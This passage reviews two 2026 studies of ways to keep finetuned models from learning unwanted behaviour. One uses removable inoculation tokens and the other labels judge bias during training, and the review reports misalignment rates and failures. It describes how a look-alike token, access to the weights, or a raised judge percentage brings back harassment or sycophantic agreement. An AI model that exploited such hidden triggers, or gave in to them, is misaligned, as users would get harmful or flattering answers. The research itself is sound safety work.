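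The problem matters beyond small experiments. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic has used inoculation in high-risk parts of training for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup safeguard for Claude Mythos Preview.

Their own method replaces the English instruction with a new token and removes the token before release. They first train the token's vectors on about a thousand pairs of answers with and without the unwanted behaviour, keeping the rest of the model fixed. They then use the token as the inoculation prompt during finetuning. Once the token is removed, no text a user types can produce it.

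The tests used models with 27 to 32 billion parameters. After ordinary inoculation with some clean examples mixed in, typing the English instruction made 12% to 32% of answers misaligned in the main tests where the comparison was informative. With the removable token, at most 8% of answers were misaligned. For Qwen finetuned on dangerous sports advice, the token reduced the rate from 32% to 0.1%.

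Removing a token does not always remove the behaviour tied to it. When Africa and Holmes skipped the first step and only gave the token the vectors of the word "thing", typing something that looked like the token could bring the behaviour back. Reward tokens might have the same weakness, so a developer who hides them should test for it.

The method failed for harassment and for agreeing with users' wrong answers. On Qwen, a typed request for harassment produced an average score of 0.50 out of 1, compared with 0.25 after ordinary inoculation. OLMo, one of the three models, also lost some of the useful behaviour the finetuning was meant to teach. Attackers with access to the parameters recovered part of the unwanted behaviour on two models. Africa and Holmes conclude that their method hides the behaviour instead of deleting it. They mention CTRL's control codes and the good and bad tokens of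 conditional pretraining as related work, but those tokens gain their meaning as the whole model trains.

### Labelling the judge instead of the response

Return-conditioned training needs accurate scores, because reward-model errors can teach the wrong behaviour. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) instead describe the judge's faults in the prompt during training. When the model is later used, the prompt describes a judge without those faults, even though training included no such judge.

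Their first experiment finetuned Llama 3.1 8B on politically biased articles. Each training prompt described the article's editorial perspective, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. At test time, the prompt described an unbiased evaluator, and another language model checked whether the finetuned model treated opposing political requests equally.

| Model | Even-handed pairs | Refusals |
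|---|---|---|
| Finetuned without labels | 49.8% | 3.8% |
| Finetuned with shuffled labels | 49.4% | 3.5% |
| Finetuned with correct labels | 64.8% | 0.5% |
| Not finetuned | 82.0% | 8.7% |

Training on biased articles made the model less even-handed, and correct labels prevented a little under half of that loss. The original model was still the most even-handed, so the labels are useful only if the biased data also teach something useful. The judge and the model that wrote the articles were both Claude models, which the researchers say may have affected the results.

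The second experiment used reinforcement learning on one-digit sums. A user proposes an answer, and Qwen2.5-7B must say whether it is correct. The model earns 1 for rejecting a wrong answer and s for accepting one, where s is a number between 0.5 and 1.5 that represents how easily the judge is swayed. The prompt gives s as a percentage of 1.5, so the model sees values from 33% to 100% in training. At test time, the value in the prompt is 0%.

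| Training | False-positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 47.9% ± 2.3 | 51.5% ± 2.8 |
| Shuffled labels | 47.6% ± 5.0 | 48.4% ± 5.6 |
| Correct labels | 21.6% ± 15.8 | 73.8% ± 19.3 |

Half of the proposed answers were wrong, and the false-positive rate appears to be a share of all problems. A rate of 48% would therefore mean that the model accepted nearly every wrong answer. The ± figures show how much the results varied across nine training runs. The method worked well in six runs, but in the other three the model kept its original tendency to agree with the user.

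The labels helped because the reward depends on s. Since s averages 1, a model without labels gets the same average reward whether it accepts or rejects a wrong answer. With labels, it can learn that rejecting gets more reward whenever s is below 1, which is true of about half the training examples. The request for 0% is therefore only slightly outside the training data, so it doesn't test whether a model can behave well for an ideal judge when every judge in training rewarded bad behaviour.

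Harris and colleagues compare their method to inoculation prompting, since both change what the model associates with flawed training data. They don't discuss control codes, conditional pretraining or the decision transformer. One objection is that developers may also describe the judge inaccurately. Harris and colleagues reply that it is easier to describe how feedback was given than to give feedback that fully reflects what people want.

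This method also leaves the model able to give low-quality answers. Raising the percentage in the prompt at test time made the model accept more wrong answers, so a user who controls that number can make it agree with mistakes again.
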